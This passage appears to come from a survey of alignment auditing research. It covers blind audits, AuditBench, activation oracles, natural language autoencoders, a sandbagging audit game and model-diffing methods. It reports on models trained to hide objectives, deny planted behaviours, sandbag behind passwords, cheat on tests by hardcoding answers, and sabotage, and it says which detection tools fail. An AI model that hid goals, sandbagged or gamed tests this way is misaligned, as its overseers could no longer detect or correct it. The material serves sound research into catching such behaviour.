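Subtracting weights or activations requires full access to both the original and fine-tuned models, which must have matching architectures. Amplified decoding needs only the next-token scores of both models, but many commercial services return only the top few scores or none. Developers have earlier versions of their own models, and many open-weight models are released with the version from before chat training, but an outside auditor of a closed model usually has no earlier version to compare it with.

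Minder and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before any chat training, and the agents did about as well as with the versions from just before the fine-tuning. The longer comparison also covers problems introduced during chat training, but it includes every harmless change from that training too. In their test, the narrow fine-tuning came last and was strong enough to stand out from those other changes.

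The comparison can only find a problem that was introduced between the two versions. If the airline's old chatbot already gave Polish customers the wrong refund rule, both models would make the same mistake, and the subtraction would remove it along with everything else they share.

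## Audits in which the investigators were not told what was planted

In nearly every success described so far, somebody knew what there was to find. In a blind audit, the investigators, who may be people or a language model acting as an investigator agent, have to choose the prompts and decide which outputs look suspicious without knowing what was planted.

The investigators still know that they are taking part in an audit, and often that every model they receive has something wrong with it. They therefore keep looking when nothing turns up and follow up oddities that a company's engineers might dismiss.

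### The 2025 auditing game

Later audits build on a game that Marks and colleagues ran in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective, trained it again to conceal that objective, and had four teams of people investigate it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting mistakes in the scoring system. *AuditBench* includes an invented example in which AI models put chocolate into recipes where it doesn't belong, because the scoring systems wrongly reward it.

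*AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found the objective, so people can uncover a concealed objective without being told what it is. But a team can use many tools at once, so its success is weak evidence for any one of them. Plain semantic search might even have been enough, since it was competitive with SAEs in the exercise Marks mentioned.

People can't repeat a blind audit of the same model, because after the first time they know what was planted. Anthropic therefore built agents that can repeat an audit as often as necessary. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. This agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

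Anthropic has since used the model from the 2025 game to test a newer kind of tool, which translates activations into English.

### Putting activations into words

Unlike an SAE, a language model that describes activations in English isn't limited to a fixed list of features that somebody has to label.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a model, which they call a decoder, to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, they might give the target model the prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" and keep only the activations from the question about the sky, which the instruction has already influenced through attention. They insert these activations into the decoder, which is a copy of the target model, ask how the assistant will speak, and train the decoder to answer "Like a pirate". If they always included the activations from the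 instruction, the decoder could learn to read the word "pirate" directly from them.

In one test, the target model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation, yet the decoder's accuracy was 18.7 percentage points higher. On an easier list that also included fictional characters and politicians, its lead was only 2.7 points. However, in the scientists-only test, Pan and colleagues asked the decoder for the assistant's most famous discovery, which somebody who didn't know that the assistant was playing a scientist would be unlikely to ask.

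Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples of more varied kinds. Some examples ask yes-or-no questions about a text. Others need no labels, because the oracle only has to predict the words that came before or after the activations it receives. To insert an activation $v$ at a position where the oracle's own activation is $h$, they compute

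$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

This keeps the direction of $v$ and discards its length, so one oracle can accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations. But it also gives a negligible difference between two models the same length as a large one.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a model that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that needed no access to internals beat the oracle. The researchers wrote two questions for each task and kept the better one, so they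 knew what sort of secret to ask about. They warn that an oracle often guesses wrongly because it isn't trained to express uncertainty.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses another difficulty, text inversion, in which an oracle might reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. An auditor could then get the same information by reading the text. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this with models trained on facts about invented people. They gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about, for example, the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time, so the oracles must have extracted something beyond the text. But when the researchers asked the trained models open-ended questions, the models were right more than 80% of the time, so asking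 a model works far better than using an oracle for facts that nobody has trained the model to hide.

### Checking a description by reversing it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn to describe activations without labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor tries to turn $z$ back into $h$. Training minimises

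$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the attempt accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this to an SAE in which ordinary English replaces the learned dictionary.

The loss does not require $z$ to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get readable descriptions by first training both copies on short, Claude-written summaries of text, then penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor accounts for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

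*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the loss doesn't require the description to be true either. Suppose a description mentions a Polish customer asking about a flight to Kraków, and the reconstructor produces the same vector if "Kraków" becomes "Gdańsk". Both versions have the same loss, so training doesn't favour the correct city. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors. For example, given a text about a royal dynasty, an NLA might name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true, so they advise reading for themes. But an auditor who learns only that the theme is refunds still has to find out what the model gets wrong.

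They also checked whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured part of the plan but not all of it.

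In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on tasks such as catching a model that has silently made something up. Every result improved early in training, but some of the auditing results could get worse later, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to when an auditor should stop training an NLA.

Describing every token also takes a lot of compute. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that on three of four datasets, describing 5% of the token positions kept nearly all of the descriptions that concerned the threat under investigation. The result therefore applies to auditors who have a threat in mind.

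In the audits of the 2025 model, agents with an NLA found the root cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could do so without the training data, which earlier work had relied on and outside auditors rarely get to see. Success was still uncommon. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, puts the success rate at 12–15%, four to five times the rate of the alternatives.

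NLAs may share the suspected blind spot of SAEs, because they also learn by reconstructing activations from ordinary text. NLAs have the advantage of using English, in which familiar words can combine to describe something new, but it is unclear whether this is enough to describe a backdoor.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* compares SAEs and activation oracles with much simpler tools. It trains versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, are visible in almost any conversation. Others appear only in a particular context. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hides coded messages about the welfare of AI systems in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is writing training data.

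Each behaviour has four versions. The builders planted it with either 40,000 documents about fictional tests of PRISM-4 or 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained the model to deny it, using one of two methods. An automated attacker got the model to confess, for instance by making its answer begin with a claim that someone had injected it with truth serum. Another language model then rewrote the confession as a harmless reply. The milder method trains on the rewritten replies, and the stricter one also uses the confessions as examples of what to avoid. *AuditBench* reports that, in the first release of the models, the confession rate after the stricter training fell from 51% to about 2% for document-trained models and from 9% to about 1% for conversation-trained models.

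The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most audits it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

Three of the tools take the model out of its usual role. One lets it continue a piece of text without any chat formatting, one has it write the user's messages, and one forces its answer to begin with chosen words. Each of these also had an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and returned all the results. Petri, an existing auditing agent, supplied summaries of conversations it had already held with the model. The logit lens shows which words a middle layer would predict next.

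| Extra tool | What the investigator needs | Audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat access | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, assisted | Generation without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, assisted | Control of the chat formatting | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, assisted | Control of the answer's first words | 51.6% |
| The same three, unassisted | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
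| Petri summaries | Chat access | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |
| SAE features | Activations and a trained SAE | Little benefit for any type of model |
| Logit lens | Activations | Little benefit for any type of model |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a trained oracle | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours, in the easiest group of models |

The best tool had the model continue plain text, and its success came mostly from the document-trained models. With it, investigators identified the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder denial training and 82.6% of audits of those with the stricter training. Presumably these models had learned to produce the documents as well as the behaviour, much as the false-fact models in the previous section revealed their training when they generated text freely. Truncating weight differences,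 which requires far more access, had a similar success rate on such models, although a different language model made the guesses in that test.

The conversation-trained models with the stricter denial training were much harder to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2%. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat.

Tools that use the model's internals clearly helped with only one of the four groups. On document-trained models with the milder denial training, five of these tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the milder training, and lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points in the two groups with the stricter training. The groups are the same size, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. Steering towards honesty caused much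 of the loss. Without it, the other four tools would average about three points above chat alone.

The SAE's best result came from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. The SAE's features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then questioned the model about policy until the bias appeared. But the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 audits of the same model with the activation oracle, and in 15 with two of the assisted tools, which don't use the model's internals.

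There is also reason to discount the SAE's result slightly, because the researchers adjusted the tools using 12 of the 56 models, including the one that is sceptical of regulation. Six of those 12 belong to the only group where tools that use the internals clearly helped, which has just 14 models. The people who chose the settings knew what had been planted, even though the investigator did not. Results on the other eight behaviours alone would show how much this mattered.

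### Good evidence and wrong answers

The researchers also checked whether a tool's output contained useful evidence, separately from whether an agent reached the right answer. Some tools supplied good evidence but didn't improve the audits, which *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the explanation is that the agents didn't make full use of their tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered unassisted text continuation, the agent never tried it. When the agent forced the opening of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

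Other tools distracted the agents. A model steered towards honesty often confesses to faults it doesn't have, and agents then spent their time investigating these. With chat alone, agents found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. With Petri summaries they found it in only 37, because they relied on the summaries instead of exploring. Petri did help agents find a model's tendency to defer to users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 out of 64.

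Agents also misunderstood good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents reported flattery instead.

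A more capable investigator would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the low scores for SAEs and other internal tools are partly due to the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5. They are also partly due to how much the agents had to read. Even after the SAE tool discarded purely grammatical features and positions where the features had nothing in common, agents struggled to tell which of the remaining features were important. An auditor looking for an unknown problem in a real model would have the same difficulty, and also wouldn't know whether any of the features was worth finding.

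### A game with normal models in it

Unlike AuditBench, the game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, led by the UK AI Security Institute, also included normal models with no planted fault. A red team prepared five models. A blue team of three or four people knew to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and had to decide which models did it and on which tests. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each model that sandbagged and at 50% or less for each normal model.

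The red team built two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a much smaller model unless the input contained a password. Cedar did this on many tasks. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8, but with the password it gave the correct answer of 11. Oak did it only on computer-security puzzles, and its password was an indentation of two spaces instead of the usual four in the text that described its tools. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks to mislead the blue team.

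| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on security puzzles, with double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A small normal model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

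In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, which is worse than the average result of tossing a coin for each model. It concluded that only Cedar was fit to release. Its stated probabilities may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded extreme values.

Transcripts misled the team about both Cedar and the normal models. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest but weaker model, which it had learned to imitate. The normal models looked suspicious. A language model that read Baobab's answers treated their 49.9% accuracy as a possible sign that Baobab was aiming for a score that wouldn't attract attention. Yew performed worse than the team expected for its apparent size because it was a copy of the small model they already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that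 did nothing.

The team also tried different prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that only a sandbagging model would improve much. Yew and the trusted reference both improved more than Cedar.

Linear probes were probably the best tool in this phase. The team trained them to recognise the model's activations after an instruction to act as an honest or dishonest character. The probes' scores were clearly higher on Cedar across many tasks, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. It had some reason for caution, because double negatives also raised the scores, and Maple looked suspicious against the small set of conversations used for comparison. The researchers later found that Maple would not have looked suspicious against a larger and more varied set.

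In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The team trained a model on one correct solution to a test problem and measured how much it improved on the whole test. Cedar improved so much that the team became almost certain it was sandbagging. But the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security puzzles and wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two correct out of five.

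Later training on a security puzzle raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. Baobab improved by 10 points on hard science questions even though it had no hidden ability to unlock. Training on a single example therefore works well for measuring what a model can do, but it can't reliably show that the model was holding back. Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve their performance.

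The researchers tried SAEs and adding noise to the weights only after they knew the answers. Noise could not distinguish sandbagging from ordinary underperformance. The SAE found features for programming errors, hedging and refusal in Cedar and Oak, which a blind team might have found suspicious. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model was for explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, so a blind team might have accused that model too. The researchers disagreed about how much the SAE would have helped.

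Some audits have been much easier. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. The results outside AuditBench vary so much in difficulty that their success rates can't be ranked:

| Audit | Tools or information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 game | Human teams with auditing tools | 3 of 4 teams found the objective |
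| Model from the 2025 game | Agent with activations and a trained NLA | 12–15% of audits, according to Dubach |
| Ten planted behaviours | Agent with hundreds of parallel chats | 7 found |
| Overt saboteurs | A person working with an auditing agent | 3 of 3 found, and neither of 2 normal models flagged |
| Sandbagging, phase one | Transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
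| Sandbagging, phase two | The same, plus further training | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

### Problems that nobody can plant

Someone has to describe a behaviour before planting it. Each AuditBench behaviour can be described in one sentence, and the builders used such descriptions to generate training data and judge the guesses. An accidental fault may have no such description. For example, the airline chatbot might be wrong about refunds only for Polish customers who booked through an agent and changed their flight, and an investigator who reported that it was unreliable in Polish would be partly right. Planted behaviours also tend to be things people already worry about, which makes them easier to guess.

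In an ordinary audit, nobody knows when to stop. AuditBench kept prompting the agent to continue until it had used its 25,000 tokens. A company checking a model before release, however, has no assurance that another hour of searching will be worthwhile, and if it finds one fault, it can't conclude that there are no more.

AuditBench also had an accidental fault. After finishing an answer, some of its models sometimes went on to invent the user's next message. The agents' task was to name the planted behaviour, so reporting this fault would have earned them no credit. The researchers found it by having a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for anything unusual that they hadn't planted. The fault appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all of them from models with the stricter denial training. On average, 11.2% of the examples in that training had a user's message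 where the assistant's answer should have been.

The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. The scan had also flagged other oddities, but when the researchers generated about 17,000 new answers to check them, each appeared less than 1% of the time.

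## Comparisons of released models where no answer is known

An ordinary model release has no planted behaviours and no list of what has changed, so somebody has to check every reported difference. If a comparison turns up none, the models may be alike or the method may have missed something.

The simplest comparisons use only the models' answers, not their weights or activations. Outsiders can therefore run them on commercial models available only through an API, an interface that lets programs send prompts to a model.

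### From two sets of answers to a claim

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, put the same 1,000 prompts to two models. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and didn't target any particular behaviour. The rest of the process has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads both answers to each prompt and lists the ways they differ, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
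2. A program replaces the models' names in these descriptions with a neutral placeholder, converts each description into a vector that represents its meaning, and groups similar vectors into clusters. The placeholder keeps "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" together.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one testable claim, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the names and assigns the claim to whichever model most of the descriptions named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, the program discards the cluster.

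For example, if 22 descriptions in a cluster call the new model more humorous and 18 call the old one more humorous, the 55% majority is too small to support a claim about humour.

The surviving claims might still reflect chance differences in those 1,000 prompts, so Kempf and colleagues tested them on 500 others. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, read a claim and a pair of answers in random order and decided which answer fitted the claim better, or that neither did. It didn't know which model the claim named. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge picked the named model on prompt $i$, −1 if it picked the other model, and 0 if it picked neither. For $n$ prompts, the frequency and accuracy of a claim are

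$$f = \frac{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc} = \frac{\#\{i : J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}.$$

Frequency is how often the two answers differ in the claimed behaviour, and accuracy is how often the claim identifies the right model when they do. A baseless claim should have an accuracy of about 50%.

There are three other measures. Interestingness is a rating from 1 to 5 of how much the difference would matter if it were real, averaged over three language models. Abstraction is rated on the same scale, from single words and punctuation marks to broad tendencies such as deferring to the user. The acceptance rate is the share of a method's claims that the judge upholds on the original 1,000 prompts, so it measures only whether the claims fit the data that produced them.

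Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, equivalent to $f(2\,\mathrm{acc}-1)$. A behaviour that distinguishes the answers to 10% of prompts and always belongs to the new model scores 0.1. So does a behaviour that distinguishes the answers to every prompt but belongs to the new model only 55% of the time. An auditor would usually care much more about the rare behaviour, because only the new model has it.

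*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a similar procedure. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference, which must pass a statistical test. The procedure splits the data by prompt, so all the answers to one prompt stay on the same side.

### Descriptions compared with SAE features

Kempf and colleagues compared their method with an SAE-based one. The SAE-based method feeds both models' answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, records which SAE features become active, and picks the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers. Gemini then turns these features into claims. The SAE therefore analyses the compared models' text, not their activations.

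The first comparison had a known answer, because other researchers had trained a version of Qwen 2.5 7B on risky financial advice. Both methods found that this version gave harmful advice. The language-model method's best claim applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%), but using it identified the right model in all 17. Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. The SAE method was better at finding patterns specific to finance, such as favouring aggressive growth strategies.

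Kempf and colleagues then compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable version and a preview from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview used more tables and headings, while the stable version used more continuous prose. The researchers' counts confirmed this previously undocumented difference. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations in 5.2% and 11.1% respectively. The language-model method identified the change as greater use of tables to organise information, while the SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. Only the SAE method detected the increase in equations directly.

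Overall, the two methods scored similarly on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language-model method's claims were more abstract, with average abstraction scores of 3.8 to 4.3 across the three model pairs, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method. The judge also usually accepted more of the language-model method's claims.

Both methods averaged above 87% accuracy on the two fine-tuned models, but on the released Gemini pair the SAE method averaged 72.3% and the language-model method 63.4%. Since 50% is no better than guessing, many of the Gemini claims were little help in telling the two models apart. The claim about tables was an exception, at 96.5%, but it received the lowest possible score for interestingness.

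The researchers also looked for the tokens where the two Gemini versions' predictions disagreed most. They mainly found differences in formatting, such as whether an equation began with one dollar sign or two.

### An agent that chooses its own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can miss differences between models that other prompts would reveal. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a language model that writes its own prompts instead. It starts from one of 50 short seed prompts, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday, a buggy line of Python, or a question about hot-wiring a Honda Civic. Over at most ten turns, it can request up to five answers at a time from each model and use them to choose its next prompts. It has access to the models' answers but not their reasoning.

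The instructions tell the agent to assume that the models are identical and to look for evidence strong enough to reject this at the 5% significance level. Once the agent has a hypothesis, it should test it on new prompts, including ones likely to prove it wrong. The final report must state what the difference is and when it occurs, or say that the agent found no difference.

The sceptical instructions are necessary because five answers from each model is a small sample. Suppose each model has an even chance of including a joke in any answer. The chance that all five answers from one model contain a joke and none of the other model's do is $2/2^{10}$, or about 1 in 500. With one prompt per turn, 50 runs can include 500 comparisons, so about one perfect split should appear by chance. An agent might also notice chance splits in many other properties.

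Google DeepMind checked the agent in three ways. In one, the agent compared a model with itself, and the rate of false findings was generally low. The team expects to reduce this rate further by having one agent propose differences and another test them.

In the next check, one copy of a model received a secret instruction, such as to avoid the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. The instructions used seven such triggers and three behaviours. The copy received its instruction only when another language model confirmed that the trigger was present, so its other answers stayed normal. A finding earned half a point for the right trigger and half for the right behaviour, with a quarter for a version that was too narrow.

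The agent often solved these problems fully or partly. When the secret rule was to answer in French if the prompt was under 30 words, the agent reported a switch to English between 175 and 180 characters, which earned full marks. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. In one run, the trigger was spelling errors, which none of the 50 seed prompts contained. The agent instead reported that one model called itself Gemini and the other didn't, which scored zero.

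The third check tested whether the agent needed a second model. A nearly identical agent was given only one model and had to find what was unusual about it. The planted changes were subtler than before, because a single-model agent could often spot the crude ones. For instance, a program rewrote the model's Python code to indent by two spaces instead of four, or the reverse, whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. Comparing two models almost always worked better. In one run, the two-model agent found the change in indentation, though not its link with animals. The single-model agent missed the change, as one would expect, because neither indentation style looks odd unless the reader knows which one the model usually uses.

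### What changed between Gemini models

The agent then compared three pairs of released Gemini models. Its 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting for each pair. Google DeepMind reports that they held up to spot checks:

| Models | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Computes Fibonacci numbers with matrices when asked for a fast method | Uses a different algorithm, fast doubling |
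| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Shows enthusiasm in speeches and diary entries with capitals and exclamation marks | Often adds emojis |
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Often adds crisis-line details when refusing requests about weapons or violence | Gives them only when the user mentions self-harm |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash-Lite | Ends every answer with a line break, even when told not to | Doesn't |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash-Lite | Often explains brand-new code under a heading about "key improvements" | Uses an ordinary heading |
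| 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash-Lite | Refuses unsafe requests with a stock reply | Sometimes complies, and otherwise suggests safe alternatives |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Often misses an exact word count | Meets it every time |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Gives stories about brave professionals varied heroes | Makes every hero male and often names him Elias Thorne |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Misreads a line break in code and misses an error | Finds the error |

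The misread line break is the most specific fault in the list. Python requires the lines inside a function to be indented, so if a user pastes `def func():` with an unindented `print(1)` on the line below, the code won't run. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the line break as a space, as software that displays formatted text often does. That turned the code into a single valid line, and the model wrongly concluded there was no bug.

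Five of the nine findings describe a weakness in the older model that the newer one lacks. A company deciding whether to release the newer model would care more about the emojis, Elias Thorne and the looser refusals. Of these, the looser refusals sound the most serious, but a standard safety test would measure them anyway.

Asking for the most "interesting" findings may also have favoured odd behaviours over harmful ones. Nine examples chosen this way show that the agent can find real differences, but they don't show what proportion of its findings were true.

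### The assumption that the user is a woman

Both output-based methods failed on the same model, a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is female. Neither detected this assumption, but both reported other differences that appear to be real. The fixed-prompt methods reported that the model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. The agent reported that it used little formatting, answered logic puzzles without showing its working, and left out the usual reminder that it was an AI when discussing medical matters.

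Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure. When asked what to wear to a wedding, the model assumed that the user was a woman, so the training had worked. But a language model classified only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to elicit the assumption. The researchers generated 200 answers to each of these prompts from both the original and fine-tuned models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. A larger test on 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

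The judges were also unreliable. Two answers about packing for Morocco gave almost the same advice on modest dress, "especially for women", but the judge counted only one as assuming a female user.

The agent wasn't limited to those prompts and could have asked about weddings. Google DeepMind blames the test model, which differed from the original in many ways that were easier to notice than the planted one. A commenter on the post added that the model had learned to write short, plain paragraphs because its training examples were written that way. They suggested training a model on answers it gave under a hidden instruction about the user's gender, which should change its style less.

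That would make a cleaner test, but an ordinary release also comes with many obvious, harmless differences. The agent's instructions let it stop as soon as it has confirmed one difference, so all 50 runs could easily report the same obvious one, such as shorter answers. It might help to give each run a list of the differences already found and tell it to look for something else.

### Searching the weights of released models

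Output-based methods can find a behaviour only if someone sends a prompt that triggers it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) examines the weight changes from fine-tuning, which don't depend on an auditor's prompts. It compares three open-weight chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the base models they were trained from, and uses the strongest singular directions of each weight change as a list of what chat training altered.

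To find out what the directions stood for, they ran a million chat transcripts through each model. For each direction, they collected the ten transcripts whose activations aligned with it most strongly and the ten that aligned with it least. GPT-5.1 summarised these in at most ten words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords. The table shows the share of directions whose summary mentioned each subject:

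| Subject | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many languages | 49.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| Refusals | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Mathematics or formulas | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Emojis | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Politics | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Midjourney | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The last row was a surprise. Midjourney is an image generator, and all three models had directions for writing prompts for it.

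Summaries of transcripts only suggest how a model behaves, so Zhong and Raghunathan also tested some of the suggested behaviours. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. They believe nobody had documented Qwen's frequent use of emojis before. Qwen's political summaries mostly concerned Chinese political essays. Qwen does follow the Chinese government's line on questions such as Taiwan, but earlier research had found this.

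OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could check whether the directions reflected it. They sampled 3,000 examples from each of two fine-tuning datasets and had GPT-4o-mini classify them. Midjourney appeared in only three examples (0.10%) from one dataset and four (0.13%) from the other. Emojis were about as rare.

However, political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples, and none of OLMo's directions related to it. Mathematics made up 4.8% to 7.7% of the samples but only 1.5% of the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a subject may not be enough to change a model's behaviour, and point out that OLMo is still poor at school maths. That seems reasonable, but it means the list of directions isn't a reliable inventory of the training data.

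The Midjourney result also needs a control. If the million transcripts include many requests for image prompts, some directions might align with them by chance. Summarising the extreme transcripts for random directions would show how often that happens.

The same transcripts limit the whole method. A backdoor would alter the weights, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't detect it this way unless its trigger appeared in the transcripts. An auditor might have the right direction on her list, but with a misleading description.

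*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a network that takes another model's weights as input. The network estimates what mixture of text the model learned from, whether someone has fine-tuned it, and which weights changed. It identified the changed weights with half the error of earlier networks of this type. The tests used small models built for the purpose, and the tasks identify where a model has changed but don't describe how it now behaves.

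### A dictionary for two different architectures

Researchers can't subtract Llama's weights from Qwen's, because the two models have different designs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, work from Anthropic, used a dictionary instead. A crosscoder resembles an SAE, but it reconstructs the activations of two models at once. Each feature $i$ has one value for a given piece of text and two directions, $d_i^A$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B. The ratio

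$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

is near 1 if only model A uses the feature, near 0 if only model B does, and 0.5 if both use it equally.

Ordinary crosscoder training favours features that both models use over features exclusive to one. A shared feature reduces both models' reconstruction errors, while an equally strong and common feature of one model reduces only that model's error, so it lowers the total about half as much. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of their crosscoder's 131,072 features for each model and prevented the other model from using them. On synthetic data with 102 concepts that were each exclusive to one model, this version generally recovered more of those concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it also produced more false positives.

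They trained the dictionary on 100 million matched pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. One feature reserved for Qwen concerned human rights and dissent in China. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Subtracting the feature's direction from its activations made it describe the protests and the military response, while adding the direction made it defend the government. A feature reserved for Llama made it assert American superiority. Steering with either feature had almost no effect on the other model.

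A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, found another feature for alignment with the Chinese government. It also found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly invented the requested text instead of reproducing it.

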